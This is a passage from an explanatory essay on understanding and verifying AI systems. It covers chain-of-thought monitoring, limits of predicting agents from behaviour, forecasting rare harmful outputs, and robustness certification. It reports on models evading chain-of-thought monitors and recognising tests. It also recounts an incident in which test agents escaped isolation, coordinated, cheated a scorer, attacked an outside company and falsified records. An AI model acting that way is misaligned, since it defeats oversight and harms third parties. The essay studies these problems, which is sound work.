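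A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the process that actually led to the answer. It may not always do so, because the model produces this text in the same way as any other, through calculations that the text doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues traced one unfaithful case in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model had started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader would have taken the text for an ordinary calculation.

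Other evidence suggests that models often use the steps they write. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the activations that their lens can read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost much less of its ability to solve mathematics problems if it could write out the steps than if it had to answer at once. The researchers interpret this to mean that the written steps stored information the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. If so, written reasoning should be most informative on tasks that the model can't do without it, and least informative on easy ones.

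A monitor can also be useful when the agent's written reasoning isn't fully faithful. If the agent writes that a photograph looks like last week's and then pays the refund anyway, the staff have a reason to check it, even if the sentence doesn't explain why the agent paid.

A 2025 paper that several OpenAI researchers helped write called monitoring AI agents by reading their chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Evidence from the following year gave some support to the word "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The system card, quoted in The Stack's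 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol's across most output lengths.

OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to do so. It also reports that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A model that misbehaves less may be safer even if it also reveals less, but the loss of monitorability weakens any evidence of better behaviour that comes from monitors reading the chain of thought. OpenAI calls for ways of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

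Astra's design also caused concern because it reportedly uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written token and the next. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in ways no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

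### Whether the parts add up

If researchers could explain any single answer on request, it would still be debatable whether they understood the model or only had a growing collection of explanations.

Arithmetic offers some hope that explanations of a model's parts can be combined. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the rough size of the sum, while another uses the final 6 and 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Ameisen and colleagues examined all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that most of the connections between the relevant features made sense across the whole set. Knowing these connections therefore gives some understanding of the whole of a narrow subject, including sums that nobody has traced.

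A refund decision draws on many subjects at once, and the same part of the model may do different jobs in each. One of the Texas features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas, which didn't matter for naming the capital but could matter a great deal in a legal question. Even if every feature were labelled correctly, an auditor still wouldn't know whether some unusual combination of them makes the agent reward a lie. The large decision tree poses the same problem, since each of its tests may look sensible on its own. The compounding errors in compact proofs are a precise form of this problem, because leftovers that are harmless individually may cause harm when combined.

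Gao and colleagues admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. If so, better tools would produce longer explanations. Just labelling 30 million features, at a minute each, would take one person about 280 working years.

For this reason researchers already use language models to help judge features, and Ameisen and colleagues remark that features may one day only need to be "AI-interpretable". Whether that would still be transparency depends partly on the definition. It might qualify under the international standards, which require only appropriate information, but it would fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

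What the person has to take on trust also matters. If an AI proposes that a certain feature makes the agent accept photographs, the staff can test this without trusting the AI, by suppressing the feature and running 200 old messages to see what changes. If an AI writes a long proof about the agent and a small, well-tested program checks it, the staff have to trust the checker, as with the four-colour theorem, and make sure that the proof establishes what they want to know. If an AI inspects the agent and simply reports that it is sound, the staff have to trust the AI, which may have the same blind spots as the agent if it was trained in the same way.

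Such a report could still be a good reason to use the agent, just as a surveyor's report can be a good reason to buy a house, but it would not give the staff the understanding behind it. A person who has only been told that the bracket circuit works must go back and ask what will happen with a longer list, which she could work out herself if she understood the circuit.

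## How far does past behaviour settle what a system will do in new situations?

The shop's staff can't see inside their agent, but they have a record of thousands of its decisions. The agent has always paid customers who attached a photograph, so the staff expect it to keep doing so. Suppose the shop now makes photographs compulsory. Until now, most customers who sent one may have had real damage to show. The agent may keep paying everyone who sends a photograph, or it may give photographs less weight now that they are required. The record is consistent with both possibilities because it includes no customers who sent a photograph only because they had to.

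Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out mathematically how much such a record can settle.

### Two world models that fit the same record

A world model is an agent's picture of what causes what, which it uses to predict the effects of its decisions. Bellot and colleagues write it as a set of equations and claim only that the agent behaves as if it used them. An intervention fixes a variable from outside instead of leaving it to its usual causes, as the shop does when it makes photographs compulsory. An agent is "grounded" if its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of each possible decision in its training environment.

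Their example is a medical agent that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 and tries to make as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell them apart. The agent is now to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table shows who recovers under treatment 0 and under treatment 1, first at the patients' usual blood pressure and then, according to two possible world models, with the second drug:

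| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug (0 / 1) | With the drug, model A (0 / 1) | With the drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

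Both models fit all observations made without the drug. With the drug, treatment 1 is better by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under model A, and worse by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 under model B. So an agent with model A would choose treatment 1, and an agent with model B would choose treatment 0. Observers who have only the record can't tell which model the agent has.

They can still work out how large the difference could be. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure was 1 anyway. Treatment 1 cures both types and treatment 0 cures only type 4, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients, and nobody has seen them with a blood pressure of 1, so the agent might expect treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The advantage of treatment 1 in the agent's world model could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6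 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

### When the record rules a decision out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if at least one decision can't be the best one under any world model that fits the record of its past behaviour. The agent is strongly predictable if all but one decision can be ruled out this way. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two options, but with ten options, we might know only that a weakly predictable agent will avoid one of them. Knowing this may be enough for its users if that option is the dangerous one.

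Their first theorem is about a grounded agent that always takes the decision it expects to work best. Suppose an intervention fixes a variable Z at the value z, and the agent sees some facts c about the case. For each decision, the record gives three numbers:

- k is the share of cases in which Z had the value z and the facts c were present.
- m is the average result in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.
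- u is the share of cases in which Z had some other value, so that nobody knows what the intervention would have done.

From these, observers can calculate the worst and the best result that the agent might expect from the decision:

worst = m × k / (k + u)

best = (m × k + u) / (k + u)

The first formula gives a decision's result if all the unknown cases had turned out as badly as possible, and the second gives its result if they had turned out as well as possible. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if the worst possible result for one decision is better than the best possible result for another. In that case, the record rules out the worse decision.

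The medical agent sees no facts about the patient, so both denominators equal 1. At a blood pressure of 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The worst possible result for treatment 1 is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the best possible result for treatment 0 is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the record doesn't rule out treatment 0. It doesn't rule out treatment 1 either, whose best possible result is 1 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

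If 80 per cent of patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates, treatment 1's worst possible result would have been 0.8 and treatment 0's best would have been 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6. The agent would then certainly have chosen treatment 1. At 40 per cent, no results could have settled which treatment it would choose. Even if treatment 0 had never worked at that blood pressure, its best possible result would have been 0.6, which is more than treatment 1's worst of 0.4. The record is therefore most useful when the conditions of the new situation were already common in the old one.

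The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, in that it is grounded, and that it always chooses the best decision by its own lights. It also assumes that the observers have measured what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues show what happens to the range when they relax the assumptions or make the change less definite:

| What the observers assume | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
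|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and aims at the measured result | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities are slightly wrong | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The agent has its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90 per cent of the healthy readings | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The patients are older and 90 per cent have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 to 1 |
| Something unknown has changed about blood pressure | −1 to 1 |

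In the last case, the record provides no information about the agent's choice, however long it is. If the agent's decisions are only approximately the best, observers can rule out an option only when an alternative is better by some margin.

Other information narrows the range. Observers could watch the agent in a second environment where someone has fixed some of the variables. They might know that no hidden cause affects both blood pressure and recovery. They could also inspect the agent's internals to try to find out which world model it has, since the theorem limits only what they can learn from behaviour.

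For some questions, a longer record of behaviour doesn't help. Suppose a bank's agent knows that 70 per cent of its borrowers from one group repay. By one common definition, the agent is fair if it expects that the same people would have repaid just as often had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent's record is compatible with it expecting any repayment rate in that case, from zero to 100 per cent, so nobody can infer from its decisions alone whether it is fair in this sense.

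These limits apply only to what can be known for certain. The theorem counts every world model that fits the record, however odd, but a doctor may have good reasons to think model A much more likely than model B. She could then make forecasts that are usually right, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability as requiring only a small average error.

### Tendencies as well as abilities

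Researchers have tried to predict a model's results on new tasks by measuring its general traits. Most have measured capabilities, where more is better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds propensities, which are tendencies such as caution or sociability. A model can have too much or too little of a propensity.

For example, they ask whether a model would prefer $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless model picks the $500 and a very timid one takes the $10. Each question therefore has an ideal band of risk aversion, which in this case runs from −3 to 1. If a model's risk aversion is θ and the band runs from l to u, the probability of a correct answer is

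P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steep the edges of the band are, and A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle. (The researchers also make the edges steeper for narrow bands.) With their adjustments and a basic steepness of 1, a model at −1 is sure to answer correctly, one at 1 has a chance of about 54 per cent, and one at 2 has a chance of about 17 per cent.

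The researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities and had GPT-4.1 estimate the bands. They then told 12 language models to behave in more or less extreme ways. The measured propensities mostly followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more, although one model hardly changed when told to be more or less sociable.

One study tested whether propensities help with prediction by training predictors on models' results from six existing question sets, none designed with propensities in mind. When a predictor forecast success on a set it had never seen, information about propensities raised its AUROC (the chance of ranking a success above a failure) by 0.019 on average, and it helped for 10 of the 12 models. On sets the predictor had already seen, the average gain was only 0.0015, which may well be due to chance.

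Propensities help more on unfamiliar questions, probably because a predictor can't rely on patterns specific to the test. But the gain is small, and moving from one set of exam-like questions to another is a smaller change than giving an agent a new job. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents that work for long periods or deal with people, but they haven't yet tested this.

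### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

A system may also surprise its developers in ordinary situations, because it handles many more requests in use than in testing. If an agent does something terrible once in every 100,000 requests on average, a test of 1,000 requests will miss it about 99 per cent of the time. In a service that handles a million requests a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

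Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such events. A language model's answers to the same request vary, so a model that nearly always refuses to give instructions for making a poison gas may still have a small probability of giving them. The researchers measure this probability for each request in a test and look at how the highest values increase as they add requests.

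As an invented example, suppose the most dangerous request in a hundred has a 1 in 10^8 chance of getting the instructions, and the most dangerous in a thousand has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. Jones and colleagues fit a line of this kind to the ten riskiest requests in a test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect the pattern to continue.

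In tests on Claude models from 2024, researchers used results from 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast how a model would respond to 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. They forecast the highest probability that any single request would get the model to provide the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

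A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such an estimate is much better than concluding from a clean test that the risk is zero. In another experiment, the researchers used 100,000 sets of instructions, such as "assist a salesperson", and forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or similar option in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 where the model had not favoured the bad option under any of the tested instructions, which is when a forecast is most needed.

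Measuring very small probabilities by querying a model repeatedly takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes sampling from the model's internal activations instead, which could provide the probabilities for such forecasts.

The forecasts assume that the requests a model receives in use come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Developers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, so the method can't forecast behaviour that nobody has thought of.

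### Why a test may not represent use

Car makers learn a lot about real crashes from crash tests. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why tests of advanced AI may be less informative.

Holden Karnofsky calls one difficulty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his doping. If developers train a system to deceive people less and then catch it deceiving less often, it may have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. The King Lear problem is that a system may behave well as long as people can correct it or shut it down, and differently once they can't. Lear's two elder daughters flattered him until he had given away his kingdom. No one can safely test for this by giving a system that much power.

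The lab mice problem is that researchers have to study today's systems to learn about more capable future ones, as doctors study mice to learn about people. Finally, the first contact problem is that systems far more capable than humans might behave in ways that nothing in our experience has prepared us for.

The Lance Armstrong and King Lear problems are most serious if a system has aims that conflict with its developers' aims. Karnofsky thinks current training methods carry a substantial risk of this, but people who consider it unlikely will worry less. A system can also behave differently in tests without having a secret plan. Volkswagen's diesel engines did so for years because their software recognised the conditions of an emissions test.

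If an agent can recognise a test, whether it is being tested is a variable like blood pressure in the medical example. When all the observations come from tests, the unknown share u is 1. The worst possible result of every decision is then 0 and the best is 1, so without further assumptions the record cannot rule out any result in real use.

The words that Gurnee and colleagues' lens picked up during safety tests are some evidence that models recognise tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which models reason explicitly about how their training or a test will score them. Neither source shows how often this happens across models. It can make a model behave worse during the test rather than better, as it did in the incident that OpenAI describes.

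### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could break into software. To pass a task, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data known as a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

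METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack on Hugging Face to tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the flags. But they had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

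METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore tentative. One investigator had followed AI risks closely but was still surprised by the attack, as she wrote in her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The agents' earlier record made the behaviour less surprising. OpenAI reports that in May, agents in training had already left messages for one another and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and that an internal team had noticed some of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's investigation also found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved before the incident. These made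 up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Someone who had combined this information beforehand might have predicted that agents would cheat on the impossible tasks and communicate with one another. An attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company would have been much harder to predict. OpenAI found some of the patterns only afterwards, with monitoring tools it had improved using lessons from the incident.

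The incident also shows a limit of forecasting from single requests. Jones and colleagues calculate the overall risk as if each answer were independent of the others. But after one agent set up the main message board, more than 50 others joined it within a few hours and began to share discoveries. A developer who tested each agent alone could have measured how often an agent leaves messages, but not what hundreds of agents would do after reading them.

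The test also differed from normal use because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way. But it has made the lab mice problem less serious, because researchers now have real examples of behaviour they had been unable to study. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

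### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that nobody can verify the behaviour of advanced AI, even in principle. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs compute. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short proof that can be applied to the shop. Suppose a checker could read any program and always determine whether it would ever pay an improper refund. We could then use the checker to find out whether any program M ever finishes running. We would write a new program that runs M and pays an improper refund only if M finishes, then check whether the new program ever pays one. But Alan Turing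 proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, so there can be no such checker.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. It doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that works only for certain kinds of program. For example, anyone can verify that the loan formula lowers the score for a late payment. Fox (2024) goes further in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that the theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

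In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. They recommend systems that always stop after a limited number of steps. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so if its input has a fixed length, a computer could in principle check every possible input. An agent that runs such a network repeatedly until it reaches some goal may never stop, unless a step counter ends the run after a set number of steps.

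Checking every input worked for the tiny models that name the largest of four numbers, because they have only about 17 million possible inputs. It wouldn't work for the shop's agent. If its model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens, which would be too many to check even if Rice's theorem were false.

Melo and colleagues also describe an easier method, output filtering, in which a second program checks each output before it takes effect and replaces it with a harmless one if it breaks a rule. The shop could add a few lines of code that block any refund above £200. If the agent has no other way to make payments, the shop can be sure it will never pay a customer more than that at once, without having to understand or predict the model. It's much harder to block refunds that customers don't deserve, because the filter would have to recognise them,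 which is the job the shop gave to the agent.

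## What must a system withstand to count as robust?

The shop's £200 limit on refunds holds whatever a customer writes, but few claims of robustness are this simple. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a European list of definitions for military AI, suggests measuring robustness by introducing errors and simulating attacks. But someone has to choose the errors and attacks, and decide how much worse the system may perform under them.

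### Four blanks to fill in

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim of robustness has to specify four things. The target is what should stay stable, and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, the target T is robust if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

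Here M is the modifier, D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures how far the target has moved. do(M = m) means someone sets M to the value m, as the shop does when it makes photographs compulsory. The claim is about what would happen under these interventions, so nobody has to carry them all out.

The bank and the shop might fill in the blanks like this:

| Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
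|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the applicant with 34 points | Debt ratio on her form | Understated by less than 0.15 | No change |
| Share of requests the agent settles correctly | Spelling | Up to three misspelt words per message | 2 percentage points |
| The agent's decision on each request | Wording | Any rewording with the same meaning | No change |

An agent could easily satisfy the second row and fail the third.

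Freiesleben and Grote see little sense in requiring a model to be robust under all conditions, because every model performs worse under some. How large a drop in performance is acceptable depends on the model's use. They would allow a much smaller drop in a model that supports doctors' decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Under their definition, every change in the domain counts equally, so a single failure refutes a claim of robustness even if the change that causes it is very unlikely. An estimate of uncertainty, by contrast, gives likely changes more weight. But the target can itself be an average. A hospital might require that a model's share of correct diagnoses stay within two percentage points on each of its five X-ray machines. The model could meet this requirement and still give some patients different diagnoses on different machines.

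### Worst cases and averages

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. The usual worst-case definition counts a classifier f as robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

where ε (epsilon) is some small number. The average version instead draws the changes at random and asks how often the output stays the same.

The loan formula shows the difference. The applicant with 34 points needs 6 more to get her loan, and lowering her debt ratio by 0.15 would add exactly 6. Any smaller understatement would leave the bank's refusal unchanged. Suppose clerks understate a ratio by 0.15 or more once in a thousand applications. If a clerk fills in her form, the refusal has a 99.9 per cent chance of standing. But if she falsifies the form herself, she will understate the ratio by at least 0.15 and get the loan.

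Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that requiring the same ε for every decision leads to absurd results when small steps connect all the inputs. If every decision had to survive a change of 0.01 in the debt ratio, the bank would have to refuse an applicant identical to the one with 34 points except for a ratio of 0.49 instead of 0.50, then one with 0.48, and so on down to an applicant with no debt and 54 points. Only a model that makes the same decision for everyone can meet the requirement, so any useful classifier must have some borderline cases in which a tiny change alters the decision.

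Hornischer also considers letting ε vary by input, but almost any ordinary neural network would then count as robust, since the margin could be too small for a computer to represent. A third option is to require that the output hold for most nearby inputs, with closer ones counting for more. Hornischer finds this promising but doesn't think the matter is settled.

### What a certificate proves

Researchers can't try every small alteration of a photograph, so even a thousand passed tests don't rule out a harmful one. A certificate is a proof that no alteration up to a stated size changes the output.

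Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such certificates for large image classifiers. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. The "smoothed" classifier, as *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) writes it, is

G(x) = the category c with the highest probability that F(x + δ) = c

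where F is the original classifier and δ is the noise. The certified radius depends on how clear the majority is:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

In this formula, σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.25, "stop sign" gets at least 97.7 per cent of the vote and no other category gets more than 2.3 per cent. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are then about 2 and −2, so R is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

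This works because a small alteration of the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud mostly overlaps with the old one, so the vote can't change much, however erratic the original classifier is. Random sampling therefore supports a guarantee about the worst case. (The researchers estimate the shares from a sample, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong.)

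Cohen and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 49 per cent of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a certified radius of 0.5. Later in 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* raised this to 56 per cent by also training the classifier on images altered to mislead it.

A radius of 0.5 is very small. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who changes them all equally can change each by only 0.0013 within this radius, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Hornischer mentions that a small sticker can make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their colour values by 0.5 is an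 alteration of size 17 or so, which the certificate doesn't cover.

A certificate also doesn't prove that the label is right. A classifier may mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and still have a large certified radius for that image. Researchers can count the correct labels in a test because they know the answers, but the images a car captures on the road don't come with correct labels to check against.

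### Why a sentence has no obvious epsilon

A word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01, and counting the letters that differ between two sentences doesn't measure how much their meanings differ. "I do not want a refund" and "I do now want a refund" differ by one letter but mean opposite things. "My kettle arrived smashed" and "The thing you sent for boiling water is in pieces" share no words but make the same complaint.

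A language model converts words into lists of numbers, and researchers can add noise to these lists. But most of the resulting lists don't correspond to any sentence a customer could write, and two lists that are close together don't necessarily mean the same thing.

Another approach is to list acceptable substitutes for each word and check every combination. With three choices for each of ten words, there are 3^10 = 59,049 versions of a message, which a computer can check. With 40 words, there are about 12 billion billion. Even if a computer could check them all, the result would cover only the substitutes on the list, not a customer who tells the story in a different order.

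For language models, Hornischer suggests that "relevantly similar" could mean synonymous. This is what people care about, but somebody has to judge whether two messages mean the same thing. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 rewordings from each of three language models. The best model preserved the meaning in 96 per cent of cases, the others in only 78 and 62 per cent. If a rewording changes the meaning, a system that answers it differently may have understood the new question.

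This problem is milder for images. Hornischer notes that researchers use several measures of distance between images and have not settled which is right. Darkening a photograph by 0.05 for each colour value is a change of about 19 on the measure above, although a person would hardly notice it.

### A thousand rewordings

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 rewordings of a complaint at random from a large collection, and the agent decides every one correctly. If the agent's true failure rate over the collection is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. At p = 0.3 per cent, the probability is about 5 per cent, and at higher failure rates it is lower. The shop can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

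This is useful if customers' messages resemble the collection, but it doesn't show whether somebody could find a wording that fools the agent. Suppose the collection holds a million rewordings, 100 of which make the agent pay when it shouldn't. A random test of 1,000 will miss all 100 about nine times out of ten. A dishonest customer needs to find only one, which he can then reuse every time and post online. The failure rate among the messages the shop receives could then be far above 0.3 per cent, although the agent hasn't changed and the calculation was correct.

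The number also applies only to the collection the shop sampled from. If one program wrote all the rewordings, they may all be polite and grammatical. Passing the test with a complaint about a kettle also doesn't show that the agent would pass with one about a late parcel.

Testing even a few rewordings of a question can reveal failures that a single rewording misses. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports on questions that models had originally answered correctly, measuring how often one rewording with the same meaning produces a wrong answer and how often at least one of five does. The second rate was much higher, and stronger models still had failures of this kind. Part of the increase comes from having more chances to fail, but an attacker who tries several rewordings has those chances too. If each rewording failed independently 10 per cent of the time, at least one of five would fail 41 per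 cent of the time.

### How much wording matters to current models

Language models' sensitivity to rewording depends on the target. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They had a language model reword the questions, discarded versions too close to the original, and used two further checks to remove those that had changed the meaning. Human judges reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the questions meant the same in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The researchers also switched off the models' random choice of words, so chance could not explain the differences in their answers.

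Rewording usually changed a model's average accuracy by 5 percentage points or less. Individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which popular misconceptions can mislead a model, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3 per cent correctly in the original wording and 73.7 per cent on average across all wordings. But its answers to 21 per cent of the questions got different grades for different wordings. A small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9 per cent both on the original wording and by majority vote across wordings, yet the two grades differed for 23 per cent of the questions. (The grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so not every difference is a change from right to wrong.)

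An average can hide such changes because they cancel out. Suppose the shop's agent settles 80 of 100 requests correctly, and after a rewording it gets eight of those wrong but eight of the other 20 right. The manager sees 80 per cent both times, although 16 customers would have received a different decision if they had worded their complaints differently.

Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were more stable, and that writing out their reasoning helped models but didn't remove the instability. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the latest ones may do better.

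*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording the questions in six benchmarks changed the models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. This is more reassuring for someone choosing between two models than for someone relying on a single answer.

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from bad scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format. One common method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options and ignores what the model would write. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under this method ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the template. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard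 deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

The researchers conclude that sensitivity to wording may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. This is convincing for average accuracy, but less so for individual answers. In their own check by human judges, only 73 per cent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, falling to 52 per cent on a set of very difficult science questions.

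In open-ended tasks, it can be unclear whether two wordings make the same request. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe a creature from another planet and scored how novel the descriptions were. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings, and its scores shifted further from those for the original wording than any other model's did. Each average came from about ten answers, so chance may have contributed. The wordings also differed in more than style, since some asked for a creature on an "alien" planet and another for an organism on "a planet other than Earth". A human writer might well take "alien" as an invitation to invent something stranger.

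### Accidents, shifts and manipulation

A system may have to withstand accidents, such as a misspelt message or a failed database connection, and distribution shifts, such as those caused by a recession or a product recall. It may also have to withstand manipulation by somebody who chooses the input that does the most harm. Doing well against one of these is weak evidence that the system will do well against the others.

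Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified eye doctors in development. In clinics in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light, though nobody had tried to fool it. A model can also do worse because the world changes, even if the equipment stays the same. One that learned in 2020 to recognise COVID-19 by a dry cough and a loss of smell would have done worse by the end of 2022, when these symptoms had become less typical of the disease.

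Protection against manipulation doesn't necessarily help with such shifts. The certificate of radius 0.5 covers every alteration within that radius, including any an attacker might design, but it doesn't cover a photograph taken in slightly dimmer light, because dimming changes the image by nearly 40 times that radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, but someone still has to know which kinds of alteration to include.

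Protecting a model against attacks can even make it perform worse on ordinary inputs. Freiesleben and Grote explain that, on the most widely held view, models are easy to fool because they use every pattern that helps them predict, including patterns that people can't see. An attacker can change these hidden patterns without visibly altering the image. If developers stop a model from using them, it becomes harder to fool but may be less accurate on normal images.

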